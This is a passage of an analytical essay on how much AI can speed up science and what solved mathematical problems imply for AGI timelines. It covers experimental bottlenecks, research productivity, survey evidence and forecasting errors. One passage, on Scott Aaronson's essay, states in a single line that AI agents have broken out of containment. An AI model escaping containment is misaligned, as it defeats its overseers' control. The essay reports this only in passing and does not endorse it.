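In the project where AI does 60% of the work 100 times as fast, making the AI another ten times faster raises the overall speed-up only from 2.46 to 2.50. Making the experiments, which are the other 40%, five times as fast instead raises it to 11.6. Once AI can think quickly, money should therefore achieve far more if it is spent on faster experiments than on faster thinking.

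AI could save laboratory time by reducing the number of attempts needed. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) reports that Claude designed proteins to attach to 15 targets, an early step in developing many drugs. Between 22% and 35% of its designs worked, compared with the usual 10–15%. A laboratory would therefore test about three to five designs for each success, instead of seven to ten. Claude produced at least one working design for 14 of the 15 targets.

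Robots can also make each attempt faster. The Acceleration Consortium's *Impact Report* (2026), from a University of Toronto group with 50 automated laboratories, describes a spin-off company that finds cooling fluids for data centres about 100 times as fast as conventional methods. *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* (Wik, 2026) describes a system built at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden that chooses questions about brewer's yeast, recommends experiments and evaluates the results with little human help. Experiments on fluids and yeast can be quick, though. Yeast cells can divide in about an hour and a half, whereas a study of ageing in mice takes years.

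Methods that rely on quick, inexpensive checks, as in mathematics, don't transfer easily to medicine. Zitnik (2026) explains in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* that biomedical tests are slow and expensive, and that their results often settle only part of the question.

Drug development shows how much the overall speed-up depends on the slowest step. A new drug often takes 12 to 15 years to get from research to approval in the United States, according to Axios' *OpenAI lobbies for expanded AI role in life sciences* (2026). Suppose a drug takes 13 years, including seven for trials in people. If AI did the other six years' work 100 times as fast, the whole process would take just over seven years, making it about 1.8 times as fast. If the trials also took only one year, it would be about 12 times as fast.

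Amodei thinks a total of about one year per drug is possible. He argues that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work, so researchers need huge studies to detect the benefit. The mRNA COVID vaccines worked very well, and regulators approved them in nine months. But conditions were unusually favourable, because the virus was so common that trials could quickly compare infections in the vaccine and placebo groups, and governments paid for factories before the results were in. Trials of a drug that slows ageing could be much slower, because its main benefit might take decades to appear. Amodei suggests looking for reliable early signs of ageing that trials could measure instead.

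He also thinks that compressing the century could double the human lifespan to about 150 years. Experts on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel expect far less. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports their median forecasts for American life expectancy in 2100 as 95 years if AI progresses rapidly and 85 if it progresses slowly, compared with 79 in 2023. Even the 16-year gain in the rapid scenario suggests that few of them expect anything like Amodei's compressed century. The forecasts don't directly test his view of science, however, because life expectancy also depends on who gets the treatments, and many panellists expected the gains to go disproportionately to the rich.

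### Ideas are getting harder to find

Research has been getting less productive for decades. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues compared the growth of research effort with its results. They found that doubling the number of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. Across the American economy, research productivity had halved about every 13 years. Progress continued at a fairly steady pace only because the number of researchers kept rising.

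This makes compressing a century harder than it sounds. If research productivity falls by half with every 13 years' worth of progress, then over a century's worth it falls by a factor of

2^(100 ÷ 13) ≈ 200

To progress at ten times today's pace even after a century's worth of progress, the world would need about 10 × 200 = 2,000 times today's research effort. MacAskill and Moorhouse use different assumptions and get 600, but a growing human workforce could not come close to supplying either amount in ten years. AI effort that grew fivefold a year would pass 2,000 times its starting level in less than five years. If these projections are even roughly right, falling research productivity is a much weaker objection to a great acceleration than slow experiments are.

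But Bloom and his colleagues measured the productivity of human researchers, and AI may not follow the same pattern. One possible cause of the decline is that each generation has more to learn before it reaches the frontier, which would hardly affect an AI that already knows the literature. Another is that the easy discoveries are gone, and that would slow AI just as much as it slows people.

### How much has AI helped so far?

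Hao and colleagues analysed 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences in a study published in *Nature* in January 2026. Scientists who used AI in their research published about three times as many papers as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations. But papers that used AI covered a range of topics about 5% narrower, and scientists engaged with one another 22% less. AI seems to draw researchers towards subjects that already have plenty of data.

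The threefold difference probably exaggerates the effect of AI, because ambitious scientists and large, well-funded groups may be more likely to adopt new tools. Much of the evidence is also about older kinds of machine learning rather than today's AI agents, because the papers go back to 1980.

An experiment would give a clearer answer, but a 2024 paper that claimed to report one provides no evidence. *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, by a doctoral student at MIT, described a company that had given an AI tool to its 1,018 materials scientists in randomly timed waves. It claimed that the tool led them to discover 44% more materials and file 39% more patents. In May 2025, after the figures had been widely cited, MIT announced that it had no confidence in the data or the results and asked for the paper's withdrawal.

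Most of the newer evidence comes from AI companies and relies on scientists' own estimates. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) studied academics who had joined an OpenAI programme that gives them free access to its models. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (2026), the survey asked 250 people to imagine an important discovery that would take ten years without AI. Nearly all of them expected AI to bring it forward, 72% by at least three years and 22% by at least seven. Saving three years out of ten would make the discovery about 1.4 times as fast (10 ÷ 7), and saving seven would make it about 3.3 times as fast (10 ÷ 3).

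These are expectations about an imaginary discovery, from people who had applied for more access to AI. The respondents also estimated that the same work would take them 1.9 times as long without AI. Alex Glynn of the University of Louisville distrusts such self-assessments, especially from AI enthusiasts, as 许 (2026) reports in *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI*. About 45% of respondents said the time spent checking and correcting AI's answers limited how useful those answers were.

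*AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a Google survey of more than 600 scientists, points to a smaller gain. Respondents report that AI saves them nearly seven hours a week. If the work they now do in 40 hours would take 47 without AI, the speed-up is about 1.2. This could be compatible with OpenAI's 1.9, because that figure is an average over eight research activities, while a scientist's week also includes teaching and meetings. Respondents put most of the saved time back into research, and many now have a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, as Amdahl's law predicts when AI speeds up the thinking but not the experiments.

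Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) is based on 207,000 research sessions and includes scenarios for how much AI could speed up science. If today's AI abilities were fully used, AI could take over 27% to 52% of researchers' hours, with a median of 38%, according to 新智元's *一周只上3天！Anthropic 35页报告* (2026). If AI's share of the work took no time, Amdahl's law would give a speed-up of 1.4 times at the low end, 1.6 at the median and 2.1 at the high end. Anthropic's own model gives speed-ups of 2.02 for statistics and 1.96 for computer science.

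In a second scenario, AI does every step that isn't physical, and output in these two fields rises by a factor of 15 or 16. By Amdahl's law, a sixteenfold gain requires that people do only about 6% of the original work, which is believable in statistics but not in most laboratories. *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), a summary on a Korean developers' forum, stresses that the scenarios aren't forecasts and that a language model supplied most of the main measures, including the ratings of what AI can do.

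According to the same summary, researchers spend 29% of their research time gathering data, 28% analysing it and 16% writing. If AI made only analysis and writing instant, research would go about 1.8 times as fast. Anthropic estimates that research takes up 37% of a researcher's working hours, with teaching, reviewing and other duties taking the rest. An AI that relieved scientists of those duties could therefore help research a good deal, even if it did no science itself.

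### Do more papers mean more progress?

In a 2025 essay, *Could AI slow science?*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point out that the number of papers has grown enormously while many measures of scientific progress have stayed flat or declined. They think the bottleneck is how scientists evaluate new work, absorb it and decide what to pursue next. They compare AI tools that help scientists write more papers to extra lanes on a motorway held up by a tollbooth.

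AI could make that queue longer. In *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Clune, 2026), a system called The AI Scientist came up with ideas, ran experiments and wrote a paper that passed the first round of review at a conference workshop. The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, so the standard was low, but a system that can meet it cheaply can do so thousands of times. The paper warns that this could overwhelm reviewers and add noise to the literature. Reviewers are also using AI. 许 reports that more than a quarter of the scientists in OpenAI's study used ChatGPT to assess manuscripts, even though many journals restrict or forbid this.

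Mistakes also spread more easily when scientists use tools they don't fully understand. In 2023, Kapoor and Narayanan reported that one kind of error had affected 294 papers in 17 fields. Information about the right answers had leaked into the data used to train models, which made the models look more accurate than they were. Better AI might catch such errors, but only if researchers have a reason to look for them.

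A correct result can still contribute very little. The physicist Matthew Schwartz let Claude look for problems that suited it, and together they built a toolkit for exact calculations. Claude then found uses for the toolkit in ecology, population genetics and about a dozen other fields. In *Claude-shaped science*, Schwartz (2026) admits that these connections were often technically correct but scientifically unremarkable until specialists steered the work towards questions that mattered in their fields.

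Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strongest against counting papers as a measure of progress, and it applies less to problems that scientists chose long before AI could solve them. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis would clearly be progress, regardless of how often it was cited. But most research has no agreed list of targets, and choosing the right question may become a larger share of the work as AI takes over the rest.

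### Mathematics, physics and chemistry

A science's potential speedup depends mainly on how much of its work is thinking. The shares in this table are illustrative, and each row assumes that AI does its part 100 times as fast as people.

| Kind of research | Share that AI speeds up | Speed-up | Speed-up if the other steps take half as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proving theorems | 95% | 17 | 29 |
| Physics theory with existing data | 90% | 9 | 17 |
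| Making and testing new materials | 40% | 1.7 | 3.3 |
| Physics that needs a new detector | 15% | 1.2 | 2.3 |

**Mathematics** has already sped up on this scale, at least by one measure. In six months, 32 of the 100 most-mentioned open problems were resolved, a rate of 64 a year, which is 16 times the previous record. The pace may not last, since AI has probably solved the easiest of these problems first. And if the goal is for people to understand the results, progress will be limited by how fast mathematicians can understand them.

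**Physics** ranges from work that is almost pure mathematics to experiments that take decades. Peter Higgs and others predicted the Higgs boson in 1964, and physicists found it in 2012, after building the Large Hadron Collider. Faster theoretical work could have done little to shorten those 48 years, though better engineering might have. A new accelerator requires tunnels, magnets and negotiations between governments, and AI can help with magnet design much more easily than it can speed up the negotiations. The prospects for faster progress are better on questions that physicists can study with archived data or in an ordinary laboratory, such as high-temperature superconductivity.

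**Chemistry** has the most to gain from robots. Its experiments are often small and repeatable, so a laboratory can run many at once. If robots could do all the laboratory work at the A-Lab's pace, about 100 times a human researcher's, and AI did all the thinking equally fast, a project would go 100 times as fast. In practice, a few slow steps would remain. Suppose a new catalyst takes four years to develop, including a one-year test of how well it lasts. Unless chemists shorten that test, speeding up the other steps can make development at most four times as fast. Running the catalyst hotter wears it out sooner, but chemists then have to show that heat damages it in the same way as years of normal use.

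## Do the solved problems show that AGI is closer?

The solved problems are good evidence that AI has improved faster than most forecasters expected, which makes late dates for AGI harder to defend. They are much weaker evidence for any particular early date, because the results also surprised people who expected AGI soon, and because AI still does badly at some work that a proof doesn't require, such as judging which research is worth doing.

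### Early optimism and recent caution

In 1958, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem within ten years. They had some reason for confidence, since their program Logic Theorist had already proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in the second chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, a work on the logical foundations of mathematics. But those theorems were simple, and people had proved them long before.

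In 1976, a computer checked the many cases in the proof of the four-colour theorem, though people had devised the argument. In 1996, a program proved the Robbins conjecture, a question in algebra open since the 1930s. Simon and Newell's prediction came true 28 years late if the Robbins result counts as important, or 58 years late if only something like the refutation of Erdős's unit-distance conjecture counts.

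Recent forecasts about mathematics have instead mostly underestimated AI. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held a four-month tournament for 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, with incentives for accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments, according to Hadshar. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the AI specialists gave it 8.6%. Two AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

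The institute's expert panel was also too cautious about the Millennium Prize Problems. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, asked when AI would solve or substantially help to solve one. The median expert gave a 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Estimates for 2040 varied widely, with a quarter of the experts above 81% and another quarter below 30%.

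Panellists who gave low chances often argued that the Olympiad was a poor guide because gifted students can solve its problems in an afternoon with known techniques, whereas a Millennium Problem can take a whole career. One panellist cited the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, who said in June 2025 that AI was very far from contributing anything serious to these problems. AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem fourteen months after the Olympiad medals.

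A forecaster who gives something a 10% chance isn't wrong just because it happens. But if the panel's 10% is spread evenly over the period up to the end of 2027, only about 5% of it falls before September 2026, and AI then solved a second Millennium Problem in November. Other forecasts were further off. In the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, the median date for a comparable feat was about 2054. As late as June 2026, the median in Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) was December 2035. That question had only 17 forecasters and requires publication in a peer-reviewed journal, but the time needed for peer review wouldn't usually explain a gap of nine years.

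### Why would a theorem come after every other task?

VentureBeat reported that AI researchers in the 2023 survey expected AI to prove theorems good enough for a top journal in 22 years and to solve something like a Millennium Problem in 27. They expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) in 24 years, three years before the Millennium-type problem. This looks inconsistent, because HLMI covers every task, including finding proofs.

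The date for the famous problem moved from about 2050 to about 2054 in the 2024 survey. AI Impacts summed up the survey as "sooner than we thought", so the date for HLMI presumably didn't move later too. If it stayed at 2047 or moved earlier, the gap between the two dates grew from three years to at least seven.

Part of the gap is reasonable, because machines that had just overtaken the best mathematicians might still need a few more years to prove the Riemann hypothesis. But a seven-year gap is harder to explain this way than a three-year one, because if the machines were also cheaper than people, thousands of copies could work on the problem at once.

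The rest probably comes from how people answer surveys. AI Impacts asked each researcher about only a few of the narrower tasks, so the two dates come from overlapping but different groups. People also don't check that their answers are consistent. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 21% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would agree by 2050 that AGI exists, but in a survey just afterwards they gave a 13% chance of AGI by 2070. The second question had a stricter definition and more respondents, but the drop is still striking given that its deadline was twenty years later.

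The researchers expected solving a famous open problem to be among the last things that machines would learn to do. AI solved two while it still couldn't wire a house, so the surveys were wrong about the order of events as well as the pace. The order matters for AGI because learning that mathematics was easier than expected, relative to other work, doesn't bring AI any closer to doing that other work.

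### Who was too slow, and about what?

Underestimates outside mathematics are better evidence that forecasters have misjudged the overall pace. Todd scored forecasts against 18 months of progress up to October 2026 and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI most. AI experts had done better but had still underestimated it. Company heads were the main exception, though developments they predicted in six months usually took six to 18.

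The forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. FrontierMath is a test whose problems might each take a doctoral student several days. In 2025, the median expert on the panel expected AI to score 75% by 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%. AI reached 94% in September 2026. Todd had forecast 32% for the end of 2026, and AI passed that before the end of 2025.

He thinks one of his mistakes was to count percentage points. When AI makes steady progress, a rise from 2% to 4% on a hard test can be as large a step as one from 10% to 20%. FrontierMath scores rose from 2% in late 2024 to about 41% a year later, which is more than four doublings. A forecaster who saw the first doubling as a gain of only two points would have expected far less. (The rule has to fail near the top, since no score can exceed 100%.)

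Forecasters also underestimated AI in other areas. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, Todd forecast a score of 23% by the end of 2026, which was above the average forecast, but AI scored 53% a year early. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it reached $100 billion in July. Even *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario that people considered extremely aggressive, projected annual revenue of $38 billion for the largest AI company in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion. Overall, though, events have moved at 70–90% of the scenario's speed.

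These misses aren't independent. If AI companies found a better way to train models, scores in mathematics and programming would rise together, and revenue would probably follow. Several of the misses on Todd's list may therefore come from one large mistake. Todd also argued in March 2025 that AGI had a good chance of arriving by 2030, so he has a reason to welcome signs of rapid progress, although he is frank about his errors.

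Some forecasters did well. Around the start of 2025, 421 people answered a survey by the website AI Digest, which had recruited them mainly through social media and its newsletter. Half of them expected HLMI by 2030. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with what had happened by the end of the year:

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning research problems (human experts = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
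| Repairs to real software | 88% | 81% |
| Professional cybersecurity contests | 62% | 82% |
| Simple computer use | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 41% |
| Combined annual revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30 billion |
| Americans who consider technology the country's biggest problem | 2% | 0.6% |

This group predicted FrontierMath results almost exactly but overestimated progress on software repairs. Those who expected HLMI by 2030 predicted higher scores than the rest but were about as accurate overall. So a year of test results gave little evidence about whose AGI date was better.

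Predictions about whole jobs have more often been too early. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five well-known predictions by September and marked four as missed:

- Geoffrey Hinton's, that AI would soon make radiologists obsolete
- Elon Musk's, that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025
- Amodei's, that AI would write 90% of code in 2025
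- Altman's, that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025

The one success was the Olympiad gold medal. The site selects the most attention-grabbing claims, so one in five isn't a fair success rate for AI forecasts in general. It also counts a prediction that comes true a year late as a miss. Still, it may be meaningful that the success was about an exam, while most of the failures were about replacing people at work.

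### Does being wrong about mathematics mean being wrong about AGI?

The simplest inference is that people who were too slow on mathematics are too slow on AGI by a similar factor. The 2023 survey can test this. In October 2023, its respondents thought a Millennium-type problem was 27 years away, but AI solved one in a little under three years, about nine times as fast. Dividing their 24 years for HLMI by the same factor gives

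24 ÷ 9.3 ≈ 2.6 years, or about May 2026

That date has passed, and no machine does every task better and more cheaply than people, so the respondents' forecasts can't all have been off by the same factor.

A weaker version of the inference is more reasonable. Suppose that someone in 2025 gave AGI a 30% chance of arriving by 2032. When AI then solves a Millennium Problem, Bayes' rule for revising a probability gives

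new odds = old odds × (chance of the proof if AGI is near ÷ chance of the proof if it isn't)

Here "near" means by 2032. A chance of 30% is odds of 3 to 7. Everything then depends on how much likelier the proof was if AGI is near:

| Chance of a proof by the end of 2026 if AGI is near | Chance if it isn't | New chance of AGI by 2032 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4% | 68% |
| 20% | 10% | 46% |
| 20% | 15% | 36% |

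The numbers are only examples, but past forecasts give some idea of which row is most realistic. If the top row were right, people who expected AGI early should have thought the proof much more likely than others did. Todd took AGI by 2030 seriously but gave AI only a 7% chance of solving a Millennium Problem by December 2027. The median expert on the panel, who expected AGI much later, gave 10% for a slightly easier version of the same event. Todd can't represent everyone with an early date. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted something like the 2026 results, and Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". Still, the lower two rows look more realistic than the top one.

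How much someone should revise their forecast also depends on why they expected AGI late. Todd had suspected a large gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas, and the panellists who dismissed the Olympiad thought much the same. That gap turned out to be small in mathematics, so anyone whose late date relied on it should revise the date a lot. Someone who expects delays because robots are clumsy, or because models don't learn on the job, has learned much less from the solved problems.

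According to Epoch AI, Ege Erdil, whose forecast for AGI is among the later ones, and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project disagree mainly about how much test scores reveal about progress towards AGI, and less about how fast the scores will rise, so a higher score in mathematics can't settle their disagreement. Lifland's group changed its forecast in November mostly because of METR's estimate of faster research at Anthropic, which Lifland and colleagues called "very unexpected". That estimate is more direct evidence than a theorem proved by AI, because the group's forecast depends on how quickly AI can improve AI.

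### Is mathematics a special case?

The opposite inference is that AI's success in mathematics is weak evidence of how well it can do other work. A computer can check a model's practice proofs, and nobody has to wait for laboratory results, but few other jobs have both advantages.

The lack of a laboratory matters for HLMI, which includes physical work, but much less for the expert panel's definition or top-expert-dominating AI, neither of which includes it.

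Checkable answers matter more, and they also bias the record of forecasts. Forecasters need questions somebody can settle, so they tend to ask about tests with clear scores. A computer can mark all five AI tests in Epoch AI's table. If AI improves fastest where answers are checkable, a record based largely on such tests will make AI's overall progress look faster than it is.

But the mathematical results took more than guessing until an automatic checker accepted an answer. Most of the results in OpenAI's October release had no complete Lean proof, yet OpenAI withdrew only three in the first four days. This is some evidence that the model can usually tell when a long argument is sound, a skill that would also help in law or engineering. The evidence is incomplete, because the model failed on most of the problems it tried and outsiders don't know how OpenAI decided which answers to publish.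 The model may also have learned this skill from automatic checks.

Asking AI to judge work that has no answer key is a better test of the special-case argument. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) built such a test, *TASTE*, in which a model reads 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and picks the one in each pair that experts preferred. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for people.

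With 92 pairs, chance alone often moves a score by several points. The standard error for a model that guesses is

√(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 92) ≈ 5 percentage points

so 60% is only about two standard errors above guessing. It is also the best of several models' scores, which makes a lucky result more likely. The gap between 60% and the human figure is more than three standard errors, so the models' weakness is probably real. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November with newer models, two scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. The sample is too small to show that models are getting worse, but it gives no sign of the rapid improvement that AI has made in mathematics.

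The test measures agreement with experts, which isn't the same as being right about which research will succeed, and the experts' preferences may reflect the fashions of a young field. If the estimate for people is right, human judges also disagree with the experts' choice almost a quarter of the time. A model with better judgement than the experts could even score poorly, although a score near 50% looks much more like guessing. The result also doesn't rule out early automation of AI research, since cheap experiments can partly make up for poor judgement.

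The way scientists use AI is consistent with this. Liao and colleagues found that scientists often ask ChatGPT what to investigate when they are exploring research directions. When they develop a specific research question, they typically supply the idea themselves and ask the model to refine or evaluate it. They follow up on its output after about a third of requests, for example to correct or check something. This is evidence of what scientists trust AI to do, which may lag behind what it can do. In mathematics, people had already chosen the famous questions, so AI could succeed on them without being good at choosing questions.

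### Are sceptics moving the goalposts?

In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Scott Aaronson (2026) has little patience with arguments that the latest achievement doesn't count. He recalls that twenty years ago sceptical computer scientists, himself included, said a dangerous superintelligence wouldn't appear without warning. People would first see AI agents break out of containment and solve major mathematical problems, even Millennium Problems, and that would be the time to panic. He writes that both things have now happened, so anyone who held this view should act on it.

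He says that if someone had sent him the news of late summer 2026 back in 2006, he would have agreed that it looked like the start of a "singularity", a runaway growth in machine intelligence, and he won't take that answer back now. He accepts that the change is very uneven. He still unloads his own dishwasher, but he doesn't expect anyone ever to need him to prove a theorem again.

This is a strong argument against naming a test in advance, seeing AI pass it and immediately naming another. No evidence can change the view of a person who does that. Aaronson's rule also prevents people from choosing the test when they already know the result.

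But people who choose a test can be mistaken about what it measures. In 1958, Newell, Simon and their colleague Cliff Shaw wrote that anyone who built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual endeavour. In 1979, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that a program able to beat everyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 and could do nothing but play chess. People were right to change the test after that, because they had learned that chess needed less general ability than they had assumed.

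The mathematical results are better evidence of general ability than Deep Blue's chess victory was. IBM built Deep Blue for a single game, whereas Claude, which helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, also writes software and runs research for its maker. But the results don't show how long AI's remaining weaknesses will last. Aaronson doesn't offer a date for AGI. His essay is mostly about whether people should take AI seriously, and the evidence from mathematics is much stronger on that question than on timing.

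Sceptics can change their tests honestly if they say beforehand how a pass would affect their forecasts. Someone who thinks research judgement is the real barrier could say now that they would bring their date for AGI forward if a model matched people on a larger version of TASTE, or designed evaluations that METR's staff would use. If AI then passed, they would have to revise the date or explain what was wrong with the test.

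### Why haven't growth and jobs changed more?

Todd reports that AI has had no large effects on GDP or employment so far, though one might expect them if it can settle century-old questions. He and most other forecasters, including many who expected AGI early, had predicted that the effects would not yet be large. Since people on both sides of the debate about AGI's timing thought this outcome likely, it does little to favour either side.

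Small overall effects are also to be expected because people were using AI for so little of their work. About 5.7% of work in the United States was AI-assisted at the end of 2025, compared with the 4% that most forecasters had expected. Even if AI doubled people's speed during those hours, doing the same work without it would have taken only about 6% more hours nationally. The $100 billion of annual revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic had reached by July is less than 0.1% of the world's output. Customers may gain more from AI than they pay for it, but the gain would have to be many times what they pay to stand out in the national statistics.

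Murphy and colleagues cite the economist Jason Furman's view that the AI boom accounted for roughly half of American economic growth in the first half of 2025. Most of this came from investment, such as in computers and software. This spending shows that companies are betting heavily on AI, and the bet could fail.

Epoch AI discusses Dwarkesh Patel's remark that models become more impressive as fast as people with early AGI dates predict, but more useful only as fast as people with late dates predict. The AI Digest survey partly supports him, since its forecasters predicted test scores more accurately than effects in the world. Revenue is an exception. It grew nearly fivefold in 2025, much more than even these enthusiastic forecasters had expected, so customers were finding AI useful sooner than either group had predicted.

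People who disagree about AI's effect on jobs may mostly disagree about what AI will be able to do. Sacher and colleagues found that people who think AI will do more of their own work also expect higher unemployment, and that this link is about equally strong among American workers and Anthropic's staff. But the study compares beliefs, so it can't show how employers will behave once AI can do a job.

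The clearest change in employment so far is among young people. *No Widespread Displacement* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found that employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. If AI caused that gap, it is affecting jobs well before it meets any definition of AGI. A similar gap could open in many more occupations without AI becoming general, because employers can hire fewer beginners once AI does the simpler part of the work.
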